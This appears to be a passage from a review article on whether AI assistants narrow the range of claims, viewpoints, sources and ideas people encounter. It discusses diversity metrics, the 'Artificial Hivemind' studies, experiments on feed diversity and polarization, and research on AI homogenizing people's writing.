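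Next, a language model split the answers into separate claims, working on three sentences at a time. There were about 70 million.

Many of these claims were the same claim in different words, so the researchers grouped them by mutual entailment. Two claims entail each other, and so belong in one group, if each must be true whenever the other is. "Claude Shannon, who was born in 1916, founded information theory" entails "Claude Shannon founded information theory", but the second does not entail the first, so these are two different claims. The software took the claims one at a time, compared each with the six most similar earlier ones, and started a new group if none matched.

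This method avoids a problem with embeddings, which tend to place opposite claims close together. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 between a sentence that calls Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it. An entailment test should separate the two sentences because they contradict each other.

The last step was to calculate Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use to count species:

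Hill–Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

Here p(i) is the share of all claims that fall into group i, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse. The part in brackets is entropy, which exp converts into a number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, each p is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, and the score is exactly 4. If it makes one claim 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each, the entropy is about 0.168 and the score is about 1.18. A plain count would give 4 in both cases, although most readers of the second model would see only one claim.

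The score is also easier to interpret than entropy. If one model makes 1,000 claims equally often and another makes 2,000 equally often, the second model's score is twice as high, but its entropy is only about 10% higher.

### Correcting for unequal samples

Samples of the same size make a varied model look less varied than it is. If a model can produce only 50 distinct claims about democracy, a sample of 1,000 claims will probably include nearly all of them, but a sample of that size from a model that can produce 5,000 will miss most of them.

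The correction starts with an estimate of how complete each sample is:

sample coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

In this formula, n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. (Sample coverage is unrelated to the share of a catalogue that a recommender shows.) In a large sample the last fraction is usually close to 1, so sample coverage is roughly 1 minus f₁/n, the share of the sample made up of claims that appear only once. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 claims. The first has 50 claims that appear once and 50 that appear twice, so its sample coverage is 0.95. The second has 400 that appear once and 100 that appear twice, so its sample coverage is 0.60. About 40% of further claims from the second model would be new, compared with 5% from the first.

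Wright and colleagues then randomly discarded claims from the more complete samples until all the models had the same sample coverage, a method ecologists call rarefaction. In the example, they would discard claims from the first model's sample until its coverage also fell to 0.60.

### What the count shows

Newer models mostly made more varied claims than older ones. This held for most model sizes in every family except Qwen, and the largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as the tested version of GPT-4o, which was released a year earlier.

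For comparison, the researchers extracted the claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic. Search scored 3,110 on average and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more varied. The true gap is larger, because the samples of search results were often less complete than the models' samples and the researchers could not correct them upwards. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, is no longer current, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

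The scores also compare what each source could show to many people. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about democracy or sends an assistant 200 different requests about it. The scores don't show whether one person learns more from one answer than from one web page.

Answers from memory scored about 940 on average. Retrieval, which gave the models web pages, made answers more varied and raised the average to about 1,600. Larger models gave less varied answers. Small models scored about 1,130, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and therefore repeat it more consistently. Small models may instead score higher because they make more mistakes, since the score counts invented claims as well as true ones.

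Wright and colleagues also compared the claims models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries they could test, the models' answers matched a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles. The local-language range was not significantly wider for any country. They asked every question in English, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, someone who asks in English about an event in another country mostly gets the English-language account.

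### How reliable the count is

Each automated step introduces errors. A language model rated the extracted claims at 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text, and estimated that the software missed one claim in every four passages. It rated the groups at 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims fit together, and found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it checked should have been in an existing group. These ratings are uncertain because their correlations with human ratings were between 0.60 and 0.68.

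When the software fails to recognize two wordings as the same claim, it counts the claim twice, which inflates the scores of models that vary their wording. Newer models may do that more. An error of this size could exaggerate small differences between models, but it could hardly explain a fivefold one.

The choice of topics is a bigger limitation. All the country-specific topics had reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, so the results may not apply to obscure subjects. They also do not apply to questions such as "should our school abolish homework?", where people want arguments more than facts.

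### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, had each model answer every request 50 times, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

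The researchers' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers from 25 models compared time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The answers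 are therefore more alike than the question alone would make them, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used software to label what each answer compared time to. In a set of the original answers, from 43 models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. This undermines the description of two clusters, but it doesn't make the models look much more original.

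Newer models did not score much better on similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, on metaphors about 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Asking for more original metaphors helped somewhat. The most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the software could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

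Neither study shows how varied people's metaphors would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

### How claims can become more varied while answers stay alike

Research that finds rising diversity is compatible with research that finds homogeneous answers, because a model's answers can be more varied than they were in 2023 and still be very similar to each other.

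The measures also respond to different features of an answer. When Wright and colleagues ran the Hivemind similarity measure on the answers from their own study, most of the improvement over time disappeared. Similarity fell by 0.2 between GPT-4o and GPT-5 but changed little for most other models. Two essays about the Berlin Wall can have the same topic, structure and tone but contain different facts. Embeddings mainly capture what the essays share, so they can miss factual differences that a count of claims would pick up.

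The studies also used different kinds of requests. Jiang and colleagues repeated the same request 50 times, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different requests about each topic. A model whose answers change a lot with the phrasing of a question, but barely change when the same phrasing is repeated, would look repetitive in the first test and varied in the second.

Hill–Shannon diversity, like entropy, pools all the answers, so it can rise even as the answers become more alike. Suppose six people ask about a tax. An older assistant gives each person one argument, and all six arguments are different. A newer one gives everybody the same eight arguments. Hill–Shannon diversity rises from 6 to 8, and each person learns much more, but the answers, which used to have nothing in common, are now identical.

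Something like this seems to happen when developers train a raw language model to be a helpful assistant. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, this training removes irrelevant material and makes answers longer, so that one answer covers what several from the raw model would have. The paper attributes most of the apparent loss of variety between answers to these two changes.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers about metaphors for time, of which 132 offered several metaphors. The Hill–Shannon diversity of the metaphors was 6.23 with these answers included, but 1.86 among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor. Most of the measured diversity therefore came from the minority of answers that listed several metaphors.

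### Comparing assistants with people

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the human comparison that the Hivemind research lacks. It uses 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in *The New York Times*, on questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five leading models from different companies wrote essays on the same questions. Software identified the main argument of each essay and which arguments were substantially the same.

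Among the human essays, 65.3% had a main argument that no other essay in the comparison shared, compared with 3.4% of the models' essays. On cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop striving for sterility. Two of the nine human writers did too, while the others wrote about topics such as religious purification, cultural differences and the influence of advertising.

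The gap is large, but the study's design probably exaggerates it. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors organizing a debate are likely to choose people who disagree. A random group of nine readers would probably have repeated one another more. The study also used only one representative argument per model, selected from several essays, which removed any variety among the model's own answers.

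The gap shrank when they asked each model for a set of essays that were as different as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, higher than the human figure. But the models' arguments were often not the ones people had made. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* offers two simple formulas for describing this:

coverage = viewpoints shared by the model and people / all of the people's viewpoints

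validity = viewpoints shared by the model and people / all of the model's viewpoints

When Kim and colleagues asked for variety, a single model covered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments, and 48–60% of its own arguments matched something a person had written. Pooling all five models raised coverage to 74%. The pooled essays included 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. Rare arguments are therefore most at risk if people rely on assistants for ideas. Low validity is less worrying here, because an argument that none of the few essayists made may still be a good one.

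### How many viewpoints one answer covers

Comparing essays with each other does not show whether a single answer gives its reader a fair range of views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this ideal Overton pluralism and distinguishes it from two others. A model has steerable pluralism if it can adopt a particular perspective on request, and distributional pluralism if its answers vary in the same proportions as opinions in a population. A model can therefore have perfect distributional pluralism even if every answer is one-sided.

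Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned Overton pluralism into a score:

OvertonScore = the average, over all questions, of (viewpoints the answer represents / all viewpoints on the question)

To find the viewpoints, the researchers gave 1,208 people in the United States three of 60 contested questions each. Participants wrote their own opinion and voted on whether they agreed with other people's. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An answer counted as representing a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint gave it an average rating of at least 4.

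On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by how many people hold them. Since 61% of participants wanted stricter laws and about 5% held the mixed position, the same answer would get a weighted score of about 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so a typical answer represented a little over a third of the viewpoints. A model that represented exactly one viewpoint on every question would score 0.17. When a viewpoint counted as represented if any of the models represented it, the score rose to 0.69. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not describe current assistants.

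The weighted results are odder, because all but one of the models scored lower than an imaginary answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question (0.52). The models averaged 0.48. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is because ratings are noisier in large groups. People may also give a lower rating to an answer that explains their view well because it gives as much space to their opponents. If so, the score penalizes some of the balance it is meant to reward. Counting the viewpoints in the text would avoid this problem, but it would miss cases where an answer describes a view in a way that its supporters would not recognize.

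Political neutrality differs from pluralism, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had scores for both qualities on seven models, and the models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted. The correlation between the two scores was only moderate (−0.41), and with seven models it could easily be due to chance.

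### The range of sources in AI search

Many assistants now search the web and cite the pages they use. Citations are much easier to count than claims because each one has a web address, and they can be readily compared with the pages an ordinary search engine returns.

The number of sources per answer is a poor measure. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while traditional ones returned 10.3. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Search GPT cited a median of three sources. But in *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which used different questions, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages on a single day in June, compared with 12.1 for Google, 10.0 for Perplexity and 4.5 for Copilot. *Scoring With the Engine* notes that these figures partly reflect each product's citation policy. A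 company could double its score by displaying more links under the same text.

Some answers have no citations to count. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found none in the answers to 11.6% of health questions and 5.7% of political ones.

Looking at which sites the systems cite is more informative. The same audit found a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for citations across websites, so a minority of sites received most of the citations. This figure is hard to judge without the equivalent for ordinary search, where Wikipedia and a few other sites also dominate. In *Answer Bubbles*, Wikipedia appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81% of queries, and Search GPT cited it for 49%.

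Some of the concentration seems to follow corporate ownership. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that 20% of the citations from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese company Baidu, went to Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao. None of the other assistants cited that platform. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited the company's news service, Toutiao, more than any other site (13.6%).

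Other evidence suggests that AI search widens the range of sources. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that less than half of the links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, overlapped with the top ten ordinary results. Most of the AI systems also cited less popular sites. A wider range is not necessarily better, though, and a diversity score would not count a shift to worse sources as a loss. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, for medical questions, AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and universities' health systems and government services less often.

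Different products also use very different sources. In *Scoring With the Engine*, the pages that the four systems cited overlapped by less than 3% on average, even for the question on which they agreed most. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) likewise found little overlap between Google's results and the sites that four AI systems cited for questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". People who use different assistants may therefore get their information from different sites but still read the same things, because many sites can recommend the same phone.

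Wright and colleagues provide some evidence that the variety of sources affects the variety of claims. Web pages tended to improve the models' answers more for countries whose topics returned more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics). They ran all their searches from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most.

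## Does a narrower range of information produce narrower beliefs?

The scores for claims, viewpoints and citations measure the variety of text that people could read. A low score is evidence that an assistant narrows people's beliefs only if seeing less varied information predicts having less varied beliefs. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption with thousands of people on Facebook and on an imitation of YouTube, and with a few hundred people who used an early AI search assistant.

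### What makes a score valid

Researchers often have to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, from something they can, such as income. Construct validity is how well the resulting score measures what its users think it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into seven aspects and emphasize that it is a matter of degree. Content, convergent and predictive validity are the most relevant to diversity scores.

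A score has content validity if it covers every relevant part of the thing it measures and nothing else. Income is an incomplete measure of socioeconomic status because it leaves out wealth, so an artist with a fortune but a low income would score too low. The diversity of an assistant's answers is also an incomplete measure of what people believe, because it leaves out everything else that shapes their opinions.

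Convergent validity means that a score agrees with established measures of the same thing. Such agreement is reassuring only if the established measures are sound. Some software in the US justice system estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but treats arrests as crimes. Two such programs may agree closely even though both miss every crime that never led to an arrest. Two measures of how varied a text is could also agree closely without measuring anything about its readers.

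A score has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that selects American patients for extra care, using their expected medical costs as a measure of need. Black and white patients with similar expected costs were not equally healthy, because costs also depend on access to care. The software could therefore forecast costs well and still measure need poorly. Similarly, a diversity score could describe an assistant's text accurately but be a poor measure of what readers believe.

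According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity has received little attention in evaluations of AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to the use of language models to judge text, which several studies of assistants' answers rely on.

A diversity score that predicted beliefs would not show that narrow information causes narrow beliefs. People with extreme political views tend to choose material that agrees with them, so one-sided information would predict extreme views even if it had no effect on those views. To test for an effect, researchers have to change what people see and check whether their beliefs change.

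### Making feeds more varied

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment with 23,377 American adults around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of about half the participants, chosen at random. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other participants. Sources on the other political side supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7%, and sources with no clear leaning supplied 35.9%, compared with 25.6%.

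A diversity metric would rate this change as a great success. Calculated from these averages, the Hill–Shannon diversity of the three kinds of source was 2.74 for the ordinary feeds and 2.98 for the altered ones, and the highest possible value is 3. (Individual feeds were probably less evenly mixed than the averages.)

People's attitudes did not change measurably. The researchers used eight measures, including how extreme people's politics were, whether their opinions on issues followed party lines, and how hostile they were towards the other party (affective polarization). For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also found no effect in any of the subgroups they had planned to examine.

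Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, and Facebook is only one of many places where people get information, so a large change in the variety of a feed may only slightly change the variety of everything a person reads and hears. Persuasion is difficult, particularly during a bitter election campaign. People also partly counteracted the change, because they were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

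Another explanation, which matters more for AI assistants, is that adding variety may not undo any effects of years in a narrow environment. The experiment made feeds more varied, whereas the worry about assistants is that they make information less varied. Nyhan and colleagues avoided making feeds less varied for ethical reasons.

### Making recommendations narrower

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) narrowed people's recommendations experimentally in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that imitated YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in all. Some people got balanced recommendations, two on the same side as the video they had just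 watched and two on the other. Others got slanted recommendations, three on the same side and one on the other. If distance depends only on which side a video takes, the ILD is 0.67 for the balanced lists and 0.5 for the slanted ones.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, they reduced the share of liberal videos by 12 percentage points. But opinions, which the researchers measured a week before and immediately after, hardly changed. The only exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates whose first video was conservative 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, so they would probably have revealed any substantial short-term effect.

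The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which videos become steadily more extreme. People watched a fixed sequence that either escalated or stayed at the same level, and which one they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions.

The political side of the first video did have a small effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Both groups had equally narrow lists, with an ILD of 0.5. ILD does not measure which side a list favours, so it could not have predicted this difference. With balanced recommendations, the first video had no detectable effect. Variety may therefore weaken a first impression, but detecting an effect in one group and not in another does not prove that the effect differs between them.

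These experiments mostly measured which side people were on and how they felt about the other side, not how many considerations they had in mind. A parent who now considers only children's sleep might oppose homework as strongly as before. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring this kind of narrowing. They reanalysed individual survey questions and found signs that the recommendations had affected how conservatives understood the minimum wage, so in the fourth experiment they asked participants whether they had learned anything. Almost 90% said they had, but the type of sequence did not affect how much they reported learning.

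### When the kind of content matters

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) did find an effect, but the experiment changed how hostile people's feeds were, not how varied. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model scored the political posts in their feeds for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to cooperation with it and support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some people and added more such posts for others.

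After a week of altered feeds, people rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than people with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. But the estimates are imprecise (the 2.1-degree increase could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1), and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

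This result is compatible with the one from Facebook. The Facebook experiment also reduced uncivil posts, but only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas the X experiment removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view. If hostility is what changes people's feelings, an experiment that mostly changes the mix of sources should have little effect.

Showing people more opposing views may not reduce polarization. Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier field experiments that tried to reduce it by methods such as showing people more content from the other party. Polarization fell in one and rose in another. The same increase in a diversity score might therefore reduce or increase polarization, depending on the added material and how people react to it.

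### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 129 studies to find out why researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist and what effects they have. One main reason is that the studies measure different things. Studies of homophily (people's tendency to connect with others like themselves) often support the idea of echo chambers, as do those that use computational methods. Studies of the content people see give it less support. Results also vary with the country, its politics and culture, and the platform.

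Accurate findings about Facebook can leave readers with very different impressions of the platform, depending on which ones a researcher reports. In 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of the content in their feed from like-minded sources and only 14.7% from sources on the other side, which sounds like an echo chamber. But only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, which sounds much less like one. Reducing this content in the experiment had no measurable effect on attitudes.

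Exposure is also likely to be confused with belief in the case of assistants. Evidence that assistants give everyone similar answers shows only what people are exposed to, and the history of echo-chamber research gives little reason to assume that their beliefs become more alike as a result.

### An early test with an AI assistant

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) measured both how people searched and what they believed afterwards. Its design is still instructive, but its results are mainly of historical interest because the assistant ran on a version of GPT-4 from mid-2023.

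In the first experiment, 115 people researched universal health care, funding for "sanctuary cities" or cancelling student debt. Each person used an ordinary search page, the assistant, or a version of the assistant that cited its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 were against and 9 were neutral. People made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay. They stated their position on a six-point scale before and after, and at the end they rated two new articles, one on each side.

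The researchers took the share of each person's queries that favoured the view that person already held, such as a supporter's request for the benefits of funding sanctuary cities, and subtracted the share that favoured the opposite view. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with ordinary search, 15.0 with the assistant and 16.2 with the version that cited sources. Since people made only about three and a half queries each, 15 points is roughly half a query per person.

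Despite this difference in searching, people's stated positions (p = 0.60) and essays (p = 0.998) did not differ detectably between systems. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large arising by chance if the systems had no effect. People's reactions to the new articles did differ. On a five-point scale, users of ordinary search agreed with the like-minded article 0.80 points more than with the opposing one, while the gap was 1.79 and 1.89 points for users of the two assistants (p = 0.002). This p-value is low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even though testing six outcomes makes a false alarm more likely.

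The count of queries probably exaggerates the difference between the systems. People using ordinary search also chose which results to open, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. The gap is about 15% of the articles that took a side, close to the corresponding figure for the assistant users' queries. People may have been similarly selective with both systems, but at different stages of the search. That would help explain why the two groups' essays were so alike.

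In the second experiment, 148 new people used a biased assistant that drew only on neutral documents and those on one side, and had instructions to favour that side. That side matched the existing view of about half of these people and opposed the view of the rest. Sharma and colleagues compared both groups with the 75 people who had used the neutral assistant in the first experiment. In the table, positive numbers are in favour of the person's original view.

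| System | Excess of queries (percentage points) | Change in position (six-point scale) | Excess of essay sentences (percentage points) | Gap in agreement with the two articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.5 | 0.03 | 35.4 | 0.80 |
| Neutral assistant | 15.6 | 0.00 | 34.8 | 1.84 |
| Assistant that agreed with the user | 42.9 | 0.27 | 51.7 | 2.44 |
| Assistant that disagreed with the user | 12.3 | 0.08 | 15.6 | 1.51 |

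The assistant that agreed with people sharply increased their one-sided queries. It also seems to have moved their positions slightly further in the direction they already leaned, although the evidence for this shift is borderline (p = 0.053 compared with the neutral assistant). People noticed when the assistant was biased against them, but when it agreed with them, they did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

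The two biased assistants were about equally narrow, since each drew on one side's documents and the same neutral ones. Entropy or ILD would give them similar scores, yet they had very different effects on what people asked and wrote. A metric would need to include the user's existing view to distinguish them. In news recommendation, calibration similarly compares recommendations with a reader's history.

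The essays also show why writing is weak evidence of belief. People whose assistant disagreed with them wrote much more balanced essays, but their stated positions did not move towards the other side.

### Would longer or larger studies find more?

Because these experiments were short, they reveal much less about years of daily use than about short-term persuasion. Liu and colleagues' viewing sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average, and Sharma and colleagues' whole study took about 20. Even Facebook's three months are short compared with the time people had already spent on the site. The lack of an effect after 23 minutes is still informative about short-term persuasion, because brief exposure can change minds. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found that the median exposure to persuasive material was only 101 seconds, and that some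 of these experiments had strong effects.

Small samples are a more serious problem for the test with assistants. The p-value of 0.998 for people's essays means that the averages were almost identical, not that the systems had the same effect. With about 38 people in each group, the true difference between ordinary search and the assistant without sources could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. For stated positions, a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the effect could be as large as half a standard deviation, about four times the largest effect consistent with Nyhan and colleagues' data. The first experiment therefore cannot show that assistants leave beliefs unchanged.

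People's previous media use probably also limited the effects. All these experiments used well-known political issues, on which most people had heard many arguments and already taken a side. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that opinions on less prominent issues may be easier to change. People often ask assistants about things they have never thought about, such as whether a particular school should abolish homework. A parent with no other source of arguments has little to weigh against a narrow answer.

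Asking an assistant a question also differs from scrolling through a feed. On Facebook, a political post competes with holiday photographs and may not interest the person who sees it. An assistant answers a question the person has just asked, and it usually selects and combines the evidence into a single text. This could make a narrow answer more influential than a narrow feed. But the user can ask for the opposing case at any time, and someone who wants an answer may read it more critically than a post they scroll past. The Facebook and YouTube results are good evidence that narrower exposure doesn't always narrow belief, but they can't establish how large an assistant's effect is. That requires measuring people's opinions after they have talked to an assistant or written with one.

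## Are people's writing and questions becoming more alike?

Writing is easier to collect than opinions, so most experiments on people who use AI measure the stories, essays and ideas they produce. These experiments mostly find that AI makes different people's work somewhat more alike. Researchers have also begun to study the questions people ask assistants, but the results so far are much less consistent.

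### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, reports an effect size of d = 0.334, which means AI-assisted work was about a third of a standard deviation more alike than unassisted work. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece resembles other people's work more than about 63% of unassisted pieces do, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

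Many of the original studies used software to measure how much texts differed in meaning, while others had experts rate the variety (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The average across these studies therefore combines measures that may not agree, since human ratings of variety often differ from scores based on embeddings.

The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and smaller in very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Asking an assistant what a school could do instead of setting homework is more like the transport task, so the overall average may understate the effect on such questions.

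A few of the studies compared essays and artworks that people published before and after AI tools became common. These studies also showed a small fall in diversity, although other changes over the same years may have contributed to it.

The two papers' titles make different claims, one about "creative output" and the other about whether people "think alike". Nearly all the evidence is about what people produced while using AI, so it fits the first claim better. The best evidence about thinking comes from a handful of studies that gave people a new task after they had stopped using the AI. Their ideas still tended to be more alike, which suggests that using AI had a lasting effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this result preliminary.

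### Stories and product pitches

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes one of the first well-known experiments, and its title states the main finding. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because it used early models and let people use AI only to come up with ideas.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write a short story and 400 write a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality. The story writers first had up to five minutes to plan without AI.

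Jo and Raghavan calculated each text's average similarity to the others in its group. If the group is treated as a list and distance is defined as 1 minus similarity, the group's average similarity is 1 minus its intra-list distance. Because each person wrote one text, the score describes how much people differ from one another. There is no agreed way to measure the similarity of texts, so they used seven embedding models and four measures of shared wording.

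The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unassisted ones in 19 of 28 comparisons, one for each combination of seven embedding models, two tasks and two kinds of bonus. The AI's first drafts were on average 43% more alike than what people submitted. Many of its stories began with the narrator waking up somewhere. Most participants asked for a complete draft (91% for stories and 83% for pitches), but they rarely submitted it unchanged.

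For stories, editing removed almost all of the extra overlap in wording, but the AI-assisted stories were still more alike when measured with embeddings. A researcher who had counted only shared phrases would have concluded that AI had no homogenizing effect on the finished stories. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, a study of personal statements by 372,793 college applicants, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that AI generally makes people's wording more varied and their ideas more alike.

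The effect also depended on how people used the AI. Jo and Raghavan measured how much of each final text was copied word for word from the AI. Stories by people who copied little were generally as varied as stories by people who wrote alone, while stories by people who copied a lot were much more alike. People chose how much to copy, so those who copied most may have been less inventive to begin with. The randomly assigned bonuses are better evidence. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made pitches significantly more varied, as measured by six of the seven embedding models, but had no significant effect on stories.

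Laboratory results may therefore not apply when people write for different reasons. A novelist wants to stand out, but a parent writing to a school about homework mostly wants a clear letter and may be happy to send the AI's draft. Participants with more experience of AI also copied more of its text. If people copy more as they get used to these tools, the effect could grow, but the experiment only compared different people at one time.

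### When AI changes the argument

People can write in a similar style and still take different positions. To test whether AI affects people's positions as well as their wording, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those used it to write a large part of the essay. The other 28 used it a little or not at all.

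A language model then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI, as it would be if the shares were about 51% and 30%. In a plot of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays clustered tightly, while the light users' essays were spread out much like those of people without AI.

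However, the heavy users chose to rely on the AI. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might well let the AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it too. Comparing everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who did not would avoid this problem but dilute the effect, since about half of those with access hardly used it.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids this objection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models and compared the revisions. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that took the essays in roughly the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

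A student wrote in one draft that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited the draft for grammar, it changed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

If every essay moved equally far in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same, so a shared direction does not by itself make essays more alike. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less diverse. The students never saw these edits and could not reject them, as Jo and Raghavan's participants often did, so the experiment shows what happens to a text if its author accepts every edit.

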